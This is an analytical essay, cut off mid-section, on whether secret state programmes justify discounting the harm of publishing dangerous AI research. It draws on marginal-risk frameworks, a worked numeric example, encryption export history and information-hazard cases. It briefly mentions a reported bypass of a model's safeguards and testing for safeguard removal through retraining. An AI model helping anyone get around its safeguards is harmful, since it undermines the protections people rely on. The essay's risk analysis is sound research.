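# "States already have it": how far secret government programmes lower the risk of publishing AI research

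## What the claim says and how it changes an estimate of harm

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes produces results that attackers could use, such as a method that makes a language model better at finding exploitable flaws in software, or a shortcut in the mathematics behind encryption. Deciding whether to publish such a result involves estimating how much harm publication would add. Some researchers shorten the estimate by assuming that states must already have the result, because intelligence agencies have large budgets, good mathematicians and long experience of keeping secrets. These researchers conclude that a paper would give dangerous people little that they lack.

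Milder versions of the claim appear in public debate. In 2026 Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre (USSC), an Australian research institute, said that China, other states or companies could be developing models "just as advanced" as the latest ones from the American company Anthropic (USSC, *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*). She was commenting on the *statement on the AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Showing that others surely have such models would take much more evidence than showing that they could be developing them. Even if some secret programme is ahead, the risk of publishing still depends on who runs it and what publication would give to everyone else.

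### Misuse uplift and the discount

Misuse uplift is how much more harm people can do with a publication than without it. Debates about releasing AI models use the same comparison under other names. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls it marginal risk, meaning the additional risk from open models (large general-purpose models that anyone can download) relative to older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, applies the strictest rules only to dangers that are "net new". A danger is net new if the same attacker could not reach the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools. By that definition, a capability that a major intelligence agency has had for years can still be net new for a novice.

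*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses "counterfactual possession" to mean having the knowledge, or soon getting it, without the publication. The discount is the amount by which a researcher lowers an estimate of misuse uplift because they believe states already have the capability. The discount therefore depends on a belief about counterfactual possession, and it can be too large even when that belief is true of some state.

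OpenAI measures how much a model helps would-be makers of biological weapons against a baseline of the tools available in 2021, which anyone can look up. A researcher who discounts harm because of secret programmes adds to the baseline something that nobody outside those programmes can inspect. OpenAI does allow itself a kind of discount if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards, but only after it has rigorously confirmed the release, judged that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announced the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. An appeal to a classified programme would normally fail the requirement for confirmation.

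### Three routes to possession: discovery, theft and purchase

To discover a result independently, a group needs people who could have the same idea, and often data and computing power as well. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought that few attackers had all of these. Its report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations. Most other groups would use or adapt models that companies sell or release. Those groups rely on open work (research that anyone may read) and open models, so there is little reason to assume they would have a new result if it were not published.

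That forecast is becoming outdated, though. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". A group that could not have found a result in 2025 may find it a year later by using a better model.

Someone who steals a capability doesn't have to do the research behind it. Over three years, Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, stole software that included at least eight cyber-exploit components, which are pieces of code for breaking into computer systems. His employer intended them only for the US government and select allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that publicly advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The court sentenced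 him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. If the broker paid roughly that much, the components were cheap for a state.

AI companies are targets too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, treats theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) as a route to harm alongside ordinary use of its products. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some US intelligence officials fear China could also steal American AI companies' research on the mathematics that protects encrypted data.

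Buying a tool takes even less skill. In the Williams case, the broker bought what had been stolen from the contractor, and the broker's customers did not need to have the idea themselves or employ a spy. The NCSC expected firms that sell intrusion tools to build AI into their products, and skilled criminals to rent AI-enabled tools to less skilled ones. Intrusion tools can spread quickly from governments' suppliers to thieves. Google's researchers first saw Coruna, a kit of exploits for breaking into iPhones, in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. In July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on visitors to Ukrainian websites, and in December it turned up on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Help Net Security's *Coruna* gives these dates and adds that most of the flaws in the kit were years old and that most, possibly all, now have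 fixes. The ten months between the first and last sightings are only a rough measure of how fast the kit spread, because it may have circulated before Google noticed it. The sightings also don't show whether each new user bought, stole or copied it.

Theft and purchase usually provide a working tool, whereas a paper usually provides an idea that somebody still has to build. Theft and purchase also complicate the case against a large discount, because if states' secrets leak to criminals within a year, a paper gives those criminals at most a year's head start.

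### What "states have it" can mean

A researcher in the United States who says that states already have a result may be thinking of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, which makes and breaks codes. But the NSA having a result doesn't help its rivals unless they find, steal or buy the same thing. States also differ in what they can find. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That threshold would have no purpose if every state programme already had what such a model could offer. The company's 2026 policy goes further for models that could automate the research of top-tier teams. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by top-tier states would not become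 significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A holder, in this report, is an actor that has a capability in working form, not just the idea for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government in 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. According to VandeHei, they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Two people could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the companies "have" an attack on encryption. The distinction matters a great deal for an estimate of harm, because a state that has only the idea may be years from using it, and a paper with code and detailed measurements could save it most of those years.

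People also treat "has it now" and "will have it soon" as the same claim. The difference matters even though a determined agency will eventually develop the capability itself. If it would otherwise need another six months, a paper saves it those six months, which is enough time for some attacks.

Last, the claim is only about states, while the conclusion (publication gives attackers little) covers everyone. In January 2024 the NCSC, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, sorted attackers into three classes and forecast how much AI would help each over the following two years. The first class was highly capable states, the second was other capable states, organised criminals and companies that sell to states, and the third was novices and activists. In phishing and other ways of tricking people, the agency expected novices to gain the most, from a low base. In writing malware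 and exploits, it expected a moderate gain for novices, a minimal one for the middle class, and a "realistic possibility" of some gain for the strongest states. The forecasts are now out of date, but the grouping has lasted better, because its main division is between the strongest states and all other attackers, including other states.

### A formula for the added harm

The readings are easier to keep apart in a formula:

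added harm = the sum, over all actors, of (harm per year with the capability) × (probability that the actor lacks it) × (years by which publication brings it forward)

Harm can be in any unit, such as money or lives, as long as the unit is the same for every actor. The harm per year is the extra harm that an actor would do with a working version of the capability. The probability refers to the moment of publication. If the actor lacks the capability at that moment, the years run from the date when the paper would let the actor use it to the date when the actor would have got it anyway. The number of years is zero for an actor that cannot understand the paper. For an actor that would otherwise never get the capability, the count needs another end point, such as the date when defenders have replaced the vulnerable systems.

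Saying that a state "has it now" lowers the probability in the estimate, while saying that it "will have it soon" lowers the number of years. Either claim reduces the sum only for the actors it covers, which may be one state, all states, or criminals as well.

Quantitative models of AI risk already multiply factors in this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. It estimates the product first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have it, and calls the increase uplift. These four factors in effect give the harm per year in the formula above. The formula's other two factors cover whether an attacker would have had the same help without the publication and how long it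 would have had to wait, which the paper's comparison does not separate out.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented, and only their proportions matter. A researcher has found a way to make AI models better at breaking into networks, and considers four kinds of attacker. The researcher first assumes that none of them has the method, so the probability of lacking it is 1 for each.

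| Actor | Harm per year | Years brought forward | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Rival state | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Smaller state | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Criminal groups | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | | | 74 |

If the leading state already has the method, its line falls to zero and 64 remains, a discount of 14%. If the rival state has it too, 44 remains and the discount is 41%. If all three states have it, only the criminals' 20 remains, a discount of 73%. "States surely have it" could describe any of these cases. A researcher who has good grounds for the first case but applies the discount for the last would put the added harm at 20 when it is 64.

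The leading state's line would usually be small with other numbers too, because an actor strong enough to have a result already would usually have found it soon anyway. Even if it lacks the result, publication saves it little time. The researcher is therefore likely to be most certain about whether an actor has the result in the case where the answer least affects the estimate of harm.

The researcher can rarely be certain who has the method, so she might put the chance of possession at 90% for the leading state, 50% for the rival, 20% for the smaller state and 5% for the criminals. The four lines then become 1, 10, 19.2 and 19, which add up to 49.2, a discount of about 34%. Raising the leading state from 90% to 100% would lower the total by only 1 more unit. Learning that the smaller state has a 50% chance of possessing the method would lower it by 7.2, so time is better spent investigating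 the smaller state than confirming what everybody suspects about the leading one.

The same calculation shows how much it matters whether a rival has the method now or will have it soon. If the rival in the first table lacks the method but would find it in six months, publication brings that forward by at most six months. The rival's line then falls from 20 to 5, and the discount is 20%, compared with 27% if the rival already had the method. Treating "soon" as "already" causes only a small error here, but the error would be larger if the rival were eighteen months away.

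Different inputs can strongly favour the claim. If the method needs a computing cluster that no criminal group can afford, the criminals' line is zero, and publication adds no harm if all three states already have the method. If criminals can use it but the states' tools would leak to them within a year, their line drops from 20 to 4, and the discount reaches 95% when all three states have it. If the rival could do damage of 100 a year instead of 10, the total rises to 254. The discount is then 4% if only the leading state has the method and 92% if all three do, so it depends almost entirely on whether the rival has it.

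### What the formula leaves out

The formula enters zero for an actor that already has the capability, which overstates how much the claim lowers the estimate. A paper may contain a cheaper version of a method that such a holder runs at great expense, or fix a step its engineers have struggled with. It may also confirm that a line of work deserves more funding. A holder can also hire people who learned the method from open work instead of training them in secret. These effects may be small, but a careful estimate would add a little for each holder.

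The lines are not fully independent either. A leak from one state shortens the wait for others, and a state that learns its rivals have a tool may use its own sooner. Harm per year is also unlikely to stay constant, since targets change and defences improve.

The formula leaves out the benefits of publication to defenders, which should be estimated separately. For example, a paper can prompt software makers to fix a flaw or persuade companies to replace old encryption. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that publication does less for attackers or for defenders if they would probably have had the knowledge anyway. If the people who could fix a weakness already know about it, the researcher should therefore reduce the estimated benefit, just as the discount reduces the estimated harm.

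But secret possession can also increase the defensive benefit of publication. Suppose all three states in the example have the method and the makers of the software they attack do not know about it. The states' attacks are then part of the baseline, so the paper adds nothing to them, but a fix that followed from the paper would reduce them. If the fix prevented 30 units of harm and the criminals' use of the paper added 20, publication would lower the total by 10. Combining this benefit with the discount in a single figure would hide the effect and make it hard to explain what changed if no fix turned out to be possible.

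### Where people disagree

Putting numbers on such things can look like false precision, and that objection has some merit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyber attack and advised against using their exact figures for decisions. They hoped the models would let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". For one of the nine scenarios, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. The experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than on probabilities. This is surely partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity can be almost anything. Still, it suggests that arguments over the discount, which tend to be about the probability that a state has the result, may not address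 the wider disagreements. Across the nine models, Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so there is no general rule about which lines of the sum will be largest.

People disagree about harm per year partly because their values differ. An American researcher may count the NSA's use of a new attack as harmless or even good, while a researcher in a targeted country would not. People also disagree about how those who have a capability will behave, because some states keep one in reserve for years and criminals seldom do.

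People disagree about how likely it is that states already have a given result. Those who favour a discount tend to think that secret programmes are usually ahead of open work, while their critics ask which programmes and in which fields. Two cases from the history of codes are directly relevant. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Differential cryptanalysis attacks ciphers by comparing how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. In each case, one can ask when an agency had the result, what it did with it, and whether other states had it too. Whether governments are ahead in AI in 2026 is a separate dispute, because a lead in codebreaking is weak evidence of a lead in training models.

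The number of years depends on how long a secret lead lasts and what ends it. A lead can end without a leak through independent rediscovery, when two parties reach the same result without learning it from each other. It can also end when a commercial supplier starts selling something close to what the state has. Satellite imaging offers evidence on this second possibility, because outsiders could see the states' lead and watch companies narrow it. The same dispute arises over the progress towards breaking encryption that AI companies disclosed to the US government, in private talks that VandeHei dates back to the summer of 2026. Unusually, companies made this progress, and the open question is how soon a rival state would match or steal it.

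## The case for discounting: secret programmes are usually ahead

### Who can read whose work

A mathematician at the NSA can read the same journals and download the same open models as a professor, who cannot read the NSA's internal papers. So an agency that does serious research in a field should know what is in the open literature plus whatever its staff have added. Cryptographers have particular reason to think this. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reported that experts believed GCHQ's claim to have found the mathematics of public-key cryptography years before academics did. IBM and the NSA also knew about differential cryptanalysis long before anyone published it.

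In the 1990s the US government also learned a good deal that never reached the open literature. American companies needed its permission to sell encryption abroad, and had to explain their products in detail to get it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials examined these products closely, sometimes down to the source code. Companies learned little in return, and officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons that the applicant had no right to hear. The report's committee was in a good position to see both sides, since its members included a retired NSA official and Martin Hellman, one of the academic inventors of public-key cryptography.

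But reading all published work only keeps an agency from falling far behind it. To be ahead, the agency has to discover things itself. Its access to published work is even a reason for caution, because an agency that lacks a result will learn it from the paper like everybody else. The argument also doesn't cover results that companies keep secret, unless they share them with the agency or it steals them. Anyone who relies on this argument needs some evidence that the agency has been working on the same problem.

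### People, money and motive

People often call the NSA the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and it has always had a strong motive to break codes. On this basis, many observers outside government argued in the 1990s that if the NSA allowed a company to export an encryption product, it must be able to break that product easily. The National Research Council noted that this reasoning would rule out any agreement on exports, since the NSA's consent would itself discredit the product.

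For the weakest exports, though, the suspicion was reasonable. The government let companies export mass-market software under its more lenient rules if it used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, found one in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also took eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. The NSA could surely have afforded a thousand of those computers, which would have cost $83 million at most and tried every key in about 22 minutes.

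Money gives an agency a lead on problems like this one, which anybody can solve by paying for enough computers. It helps much less as keys get longer. At the same speed, a thousand computers would need almost three years to try every 56-bit key, and no budget would be enough for a 128-bit key. Breaking a cipher with keys that long takes a new idea, which a large staff makes more likely but can't guarantee.

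Some results also require resources other than mathematicians, such as computer chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that China could not build more powerful AI models than the United States without American chips, because it cannot make enough of its own. If he is right, a strong motive and a large staff would not make up for the shortage. So a researcher who discounts harm because of an agency's resources should ask whether the agency has what it took to produce the result.

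### If states can steal it anyway

A state that cannot discover a result itself may be able to steal it. The National Research Council observed that a single encryption program taken abroad could be copied without limit, and that the hostile countries whose messages the United States most wanted to read were the most likely to pirate it. On this view, a laboratory that withholds its work mainly deprives people who obey the rules, including defenders.

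About a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a related complaint in June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone because it could not practically enforce a nationality rule. The security leaders wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

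The theft argument is weaker when the risk depends on how many people have the technology. A thief usually supplies one customer, who may well keep the stolen item secret, while a published paper is available to everyone at once. In 1993 it emerged that US prosecutors were investigating Philip Zimmermann, who had written PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail. Somebody else had posted it on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. The National Research Council explained the government's concern by saying that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would pose no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might.

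Officials also thought it worthwhile to make copying slightly harder. They allowed the export of Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had working source code printed in it, but not of a floppy disk containing the same code. Cryptographers thought this was ridiculous, since terrorists could type in the code themselves. The council had some sympathy with the officials, because typing gives an adversary another chance to make mistakes, and a policy of denial works by combining several such obstacles. Having to steal a result is also an obstacle, and usually a bigger one than typing. A discount is therefore justified only if the theft is likely and would happen soon, and if the stolen result would reach the attackers who account for most of the harm.

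### Full disclosure

Computer security has a long tradition of full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw. Its supporters argue that criminals or spies may already be exploiting the flaw, so silence mainly keeps the victims from finding out. Victims who know about the flaw can stop using the product or demand a repair. Many researchers now tell the maker first and publish once there is a fix or a deadline has passed.

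The National Research Council similarly argued for open work on encryption, because outside experts can find flaws in a method only if they can see it. It wanted the public to use encryption products whose designs these experts could examine.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure often works well for software. The maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own, since software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. Disclosure works less well for master keys. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.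 Disclosure is worse still in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better defences, such as bunkers.

In arguments for disclosure, "attackers already know" can mean that at least one attacker knows. One is enough to put every user at risk and so justify a warning, but the paper can still do harm because all the other attackers can read it. A defender of the discount has to show that most of the dangerous attackers already have the technique. If they can show only that a few have it, they may still have a good case for publishing, but that case depends on the benefit to defenders.

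### Foreign availability and the encryption dispute

The foreign availability test in US export law is a formal version of the idea that others already have it. The test is whether a buyer could get a comparable item from another country. If so, refusing an export licence costs an American company a sale and denies the buyer very little. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the law required the Commerce Department to consider whether substantially equivalent foreign items existed. But most strong encryption counted as a munition, and for munitions the State Department could ignore foreign availability.

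The government aimed to keep strong encryption away from foreigners whose messages it wanted to read, so the "misuse" in this dispute was foreigners keeping their messages secret. Critics such as Henry Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, argued that export controls could succeed only if the technology was unavailable outside the United States. But it seemed to be available there. By March 1996 the American firm Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, many of them foreign, and judged the foreign products comparable in quality to American ones.

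The National Research Council examined the evidence for the count. The firm had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. The brochures alone showed serious weaknesses. One British product accepted single-character keys, and an Israeli one let users set the minimum key length to zero. Similar American products were probably no better on average. More importantly, most customers wanted encryption inside the software they already used, and the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software that included it.

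The council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, even though a determined buyer could get it elsewhere. It could not tell how much of the delay was due to the controls rather than a lack of interest in security, since few Americans used encryption either. It also thought the controls did nothing to stop major powers, which designed their own codes. Large companies and rich governments were generally more likely to design their own than small companies and poor governments, so an export that was worthless to one foreign buyer could be valuable to another.

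Officials and American companies also disagreed about which foreign sales mattered. Officials considered what foreign firms were selling at the time of the decision, while the companies worried about what those firms would sell next. The council recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them, partly because it feared that strict controls would create foreign competitors and so make the controls pointless.

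Later in 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, as Hecker (1999) recounts in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations*. The move might have given the industry the foreign availability test it wanted, but the president's order exempted encryption from those provisions. The president held that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the question of foreign availability could not go before the public or the courts without exposing classified information. Until then both sides had at least been able to buy the foreign products and try them, but a researcher who appeals to a secret programme has no product to check in this way.

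### Marginal risk as a stricter test

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors ask for more evidence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They want anyone who assesses a danger from open models to take six steps:

1. Name the attack, the attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the harm that already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
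5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that those six studies could still be right, but could not by themselves show an increase in risk.

The paper also examined two cases. Attackers looking for software vulnerabilities already had free tools, such as programs that feed software unexpected input until it fails. The authors knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, could be tuned to depict a specific person, and had already caused documented harm. Anyone who considered only whether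 tools already existed would have dismissed both risks.

An assessor could in principle count secret programmes in the second step, as part of the harm that already happens, but would need evidence of them. This makes the framework much stricter than the usual argument that states surely have the capability already. As its authors said, the framework is not a complete rule for deciding on release, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its ratings also go out of date. The low rating for vulnerability search, from February 2024, was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

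By June 2026 the US government was worried enough about this ability to issue its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's understanding was that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. This is a good argument from availability because it names a product that a sceptic can try on the same software. But it is narrow, since it covers one demonstration and gives little evidence about what else the bypass might unlock. Anthropic and its partners later proposed a scale for rating such bypasses, with "capability gain" as one of its four criteria, according to GovCon Wire.

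### A baseline that moves

Companies also compare their models with one another's. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard keeps changing. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to justify deploying a model on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors' models, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the framework down for this.

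The total risk can keep growing even if each comparison is accurate. If every release is allowed to add 10% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to boiling a frog, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope for open models. The comparison can also include models that don't exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then act recklessly because it expects its competitors to. An appeal to secret state programmes can be abused in the same way.

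The most detailed recent version of the test is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It recommends comparing an open model with existing tools and closed models before release. A model that surpasses the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a lighter check. The framework also says developers should test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by retraining it, since the built-in safeguards may not survive. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. But they also tell developers to review the accumulated risk of successive releases periodically, which guards against a gradual increase that a single comparison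 misses.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The argument reached a much wider public on July 24, 2026, when American technology companies published a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter admits that developers cannot control weights once they have released them. It nevertheless applies the arguments from full disclosure and from theft to whole models, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers already use, and that closed models are not inherently safe because outsiders can breach them.

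There is some evidence that open models help defenders. After a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. Investigators instead used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions, The Next Web reports. There is less support for the claim that attackers already have advanced AI. The letter doesn't say which attackers have it or how good it is, so we can't estimate how much a new open model would help those who don't.

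Three days later, Amodei replied for Anthropic, which had not signed. He opposed a ban on open-weight models but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release to settle such questions.

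Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model of all may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. But he treats the misuse of released models as a separate danger that is no smaller because a government may have something worse.

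## The case against discounting: one holder is not every attacker

An army that trained a dangerous AI model in secret would have good reasons to keep it from criminals and rival armies. The army might still attack people with the model, but nobody else could until someone leaked, rediscovered or published it. Critics of the discount argue that a state's secrecy therefore protects people from every other attacker, and that publication ends this protection.

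The American stealth programme shows how closely a state can guard a lead. The Pentagon gave the programme its highest level of classification in 1976 and did not admit until November 1988 that it had the F-117, an attack aircraft that radar could barely detect. The plane had first flown seven years earlier. Even Britain heard of it only in late 1985 (Westwick 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*). The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s and probably stepped up its research only in the early 1980s, according to declassified documents collected by Richelson (2013). An engineer who worked out in 1982 how to build such a plane could have said correctly that a state already had it, but publishing the method would still have helped the Soviet Union. IBM later gave a similar reason for its long silence about differential cryptanalysis.

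Soviet analysts knew of the stealth work by 1975 from the American trade press. But knowing about the programme didn't give them the aircraft, and the details in the press were unreliable. Published estimates of how large the later B-2 bomber would look to radar ranged from five square metres to a millionth of a square metre.

### Who gains most from a paper

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors" when asking who would get a result without publication. They write that a state that runs disinformation campaigns may well employ people who could do the research themselves, but that many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. They expect publication to help most in a "Goldilocks zone", among actors who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

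The size of this zone depends on the result. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even strong attackers gain from reading about it. If the result comes as a ready-made program, people with almost no skill gain too. One AI publication can do both, because its parts help different people. The idea matters most to strong groups that had narrowly missed it. The code matters most to weaker groups, since strong ones could rewrite it from the paper. The trained weights matter to anyone who can't afford the training. So an author may be right that several states already have the idea and still do harm by releasing code that mainly helps criminals.

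Biologists face the same problem. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the danger of a result depends on the number and skill of the people who might misuse it. Researchers can share easily discovered results widely if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, because those attackers probably know them or will soon. But when there are many unskilled attackers, publicising even an easy result can be risky, since many of them would never have found it. Discounting may therefore still be reasonable where only large states could use the knowledge, as with nuclear weapons.

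### Rules borrowed from software security

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, but held back the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term security researchers use for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

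The company's critics borrowed arguments from the same field. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat and help detect it. They defended publishing it by arguing that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders need to know the attack, and that secrecy is a poor defence. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile, and one pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous, but when his own team released one, he wrote that they were, and that this was a reason for more openness.

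Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments depend on how easy software is to patch, and that other fields differ. HIV has no vaccine, and airports had no cheap way to stop drones when they wrote. They thought much AI misuse would be hard to patch because it exploits ordinary social life. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change.

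Detecting AI output is only a partial remedy. Grover's developers found that filtering its articles through their detector left ones that were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Some defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own, so a paper may give them little they would not have found anyway.

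Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They reasoned from the features of each field and did not count actual harms. They also left out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, which could outweigh a loss of security.

Their argument needs some adjustment for AI that finds software flaws, because the targets are programs, which can be patched. A company can patch each flaw that a published method finds, but attackers can keep using the method to look for others. Whether publication favours defence then depends on whether software makers use the method faster than attackers do.

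They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. They write that an author should ask what decision the whole field ought to adopt. If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, the prediction comes true, although the ten together could have prevented it. This rule is sound for setting norms, but it doesn't help forecast the effect of a single paper. It also doesn't apply to secret programmes, which will not soon publish their results.

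### Drawing attackers' attention to an idea

The attackers discussed so far want the capability but lack the means. Others have never thought of it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes three ways true information can help attackers. It can give them specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or a general idea without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. It can also create an attention hazard by pointing to a potent idea, even if the idea is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has many options to search through, and anyone who publicises the most promising ones shortens that search.

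In 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that had apparently come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. One file was a message to Atif, dated April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation. Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological and chemical weapons and noted that "the enemy" had been thinking about them since before the First World War. He admitted that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings that they were easy to make.

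The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reports that the two men started a weapons programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. It suggests that the warning may have come from William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

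The message is evidence against the claim that publicity is harmless when states already have a weapon. By Zawahiri's account, governments had been interested in these weapons for more than eighty years, but al-Qaeda's leaders noticed only after public warnings. Still, this is one man's explanation in one message. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway. Both accounts could be true if the attack prompted a general interest in such weapons and the warnings directed it towards biological ones.

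The programme also failed. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the scientist who replaced him had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar after the US-led invasion of October 2001. Publicity had apparently prompted al-Qaeda to try, but the group still needed a dangerous strain and staff, which publicity could not provide.

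Lewis and colleagues list one way authors can reduce an attention hazard, which is not to dwell on how others could misuse their work. But if attackers overlook the warning, defenders may too. Lewis and colleagues also point out that loud arguments over publication increase the hazard, because they publicise the result and show attackers which approaches experts fear. This can happen even if the final decision is to withhold the work.

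### The Soviet theory behind American stealth

A secret programme may have an idea without the capability. This can happen even in the country where the idea originated, as it did with stealth in the Soviet Union.

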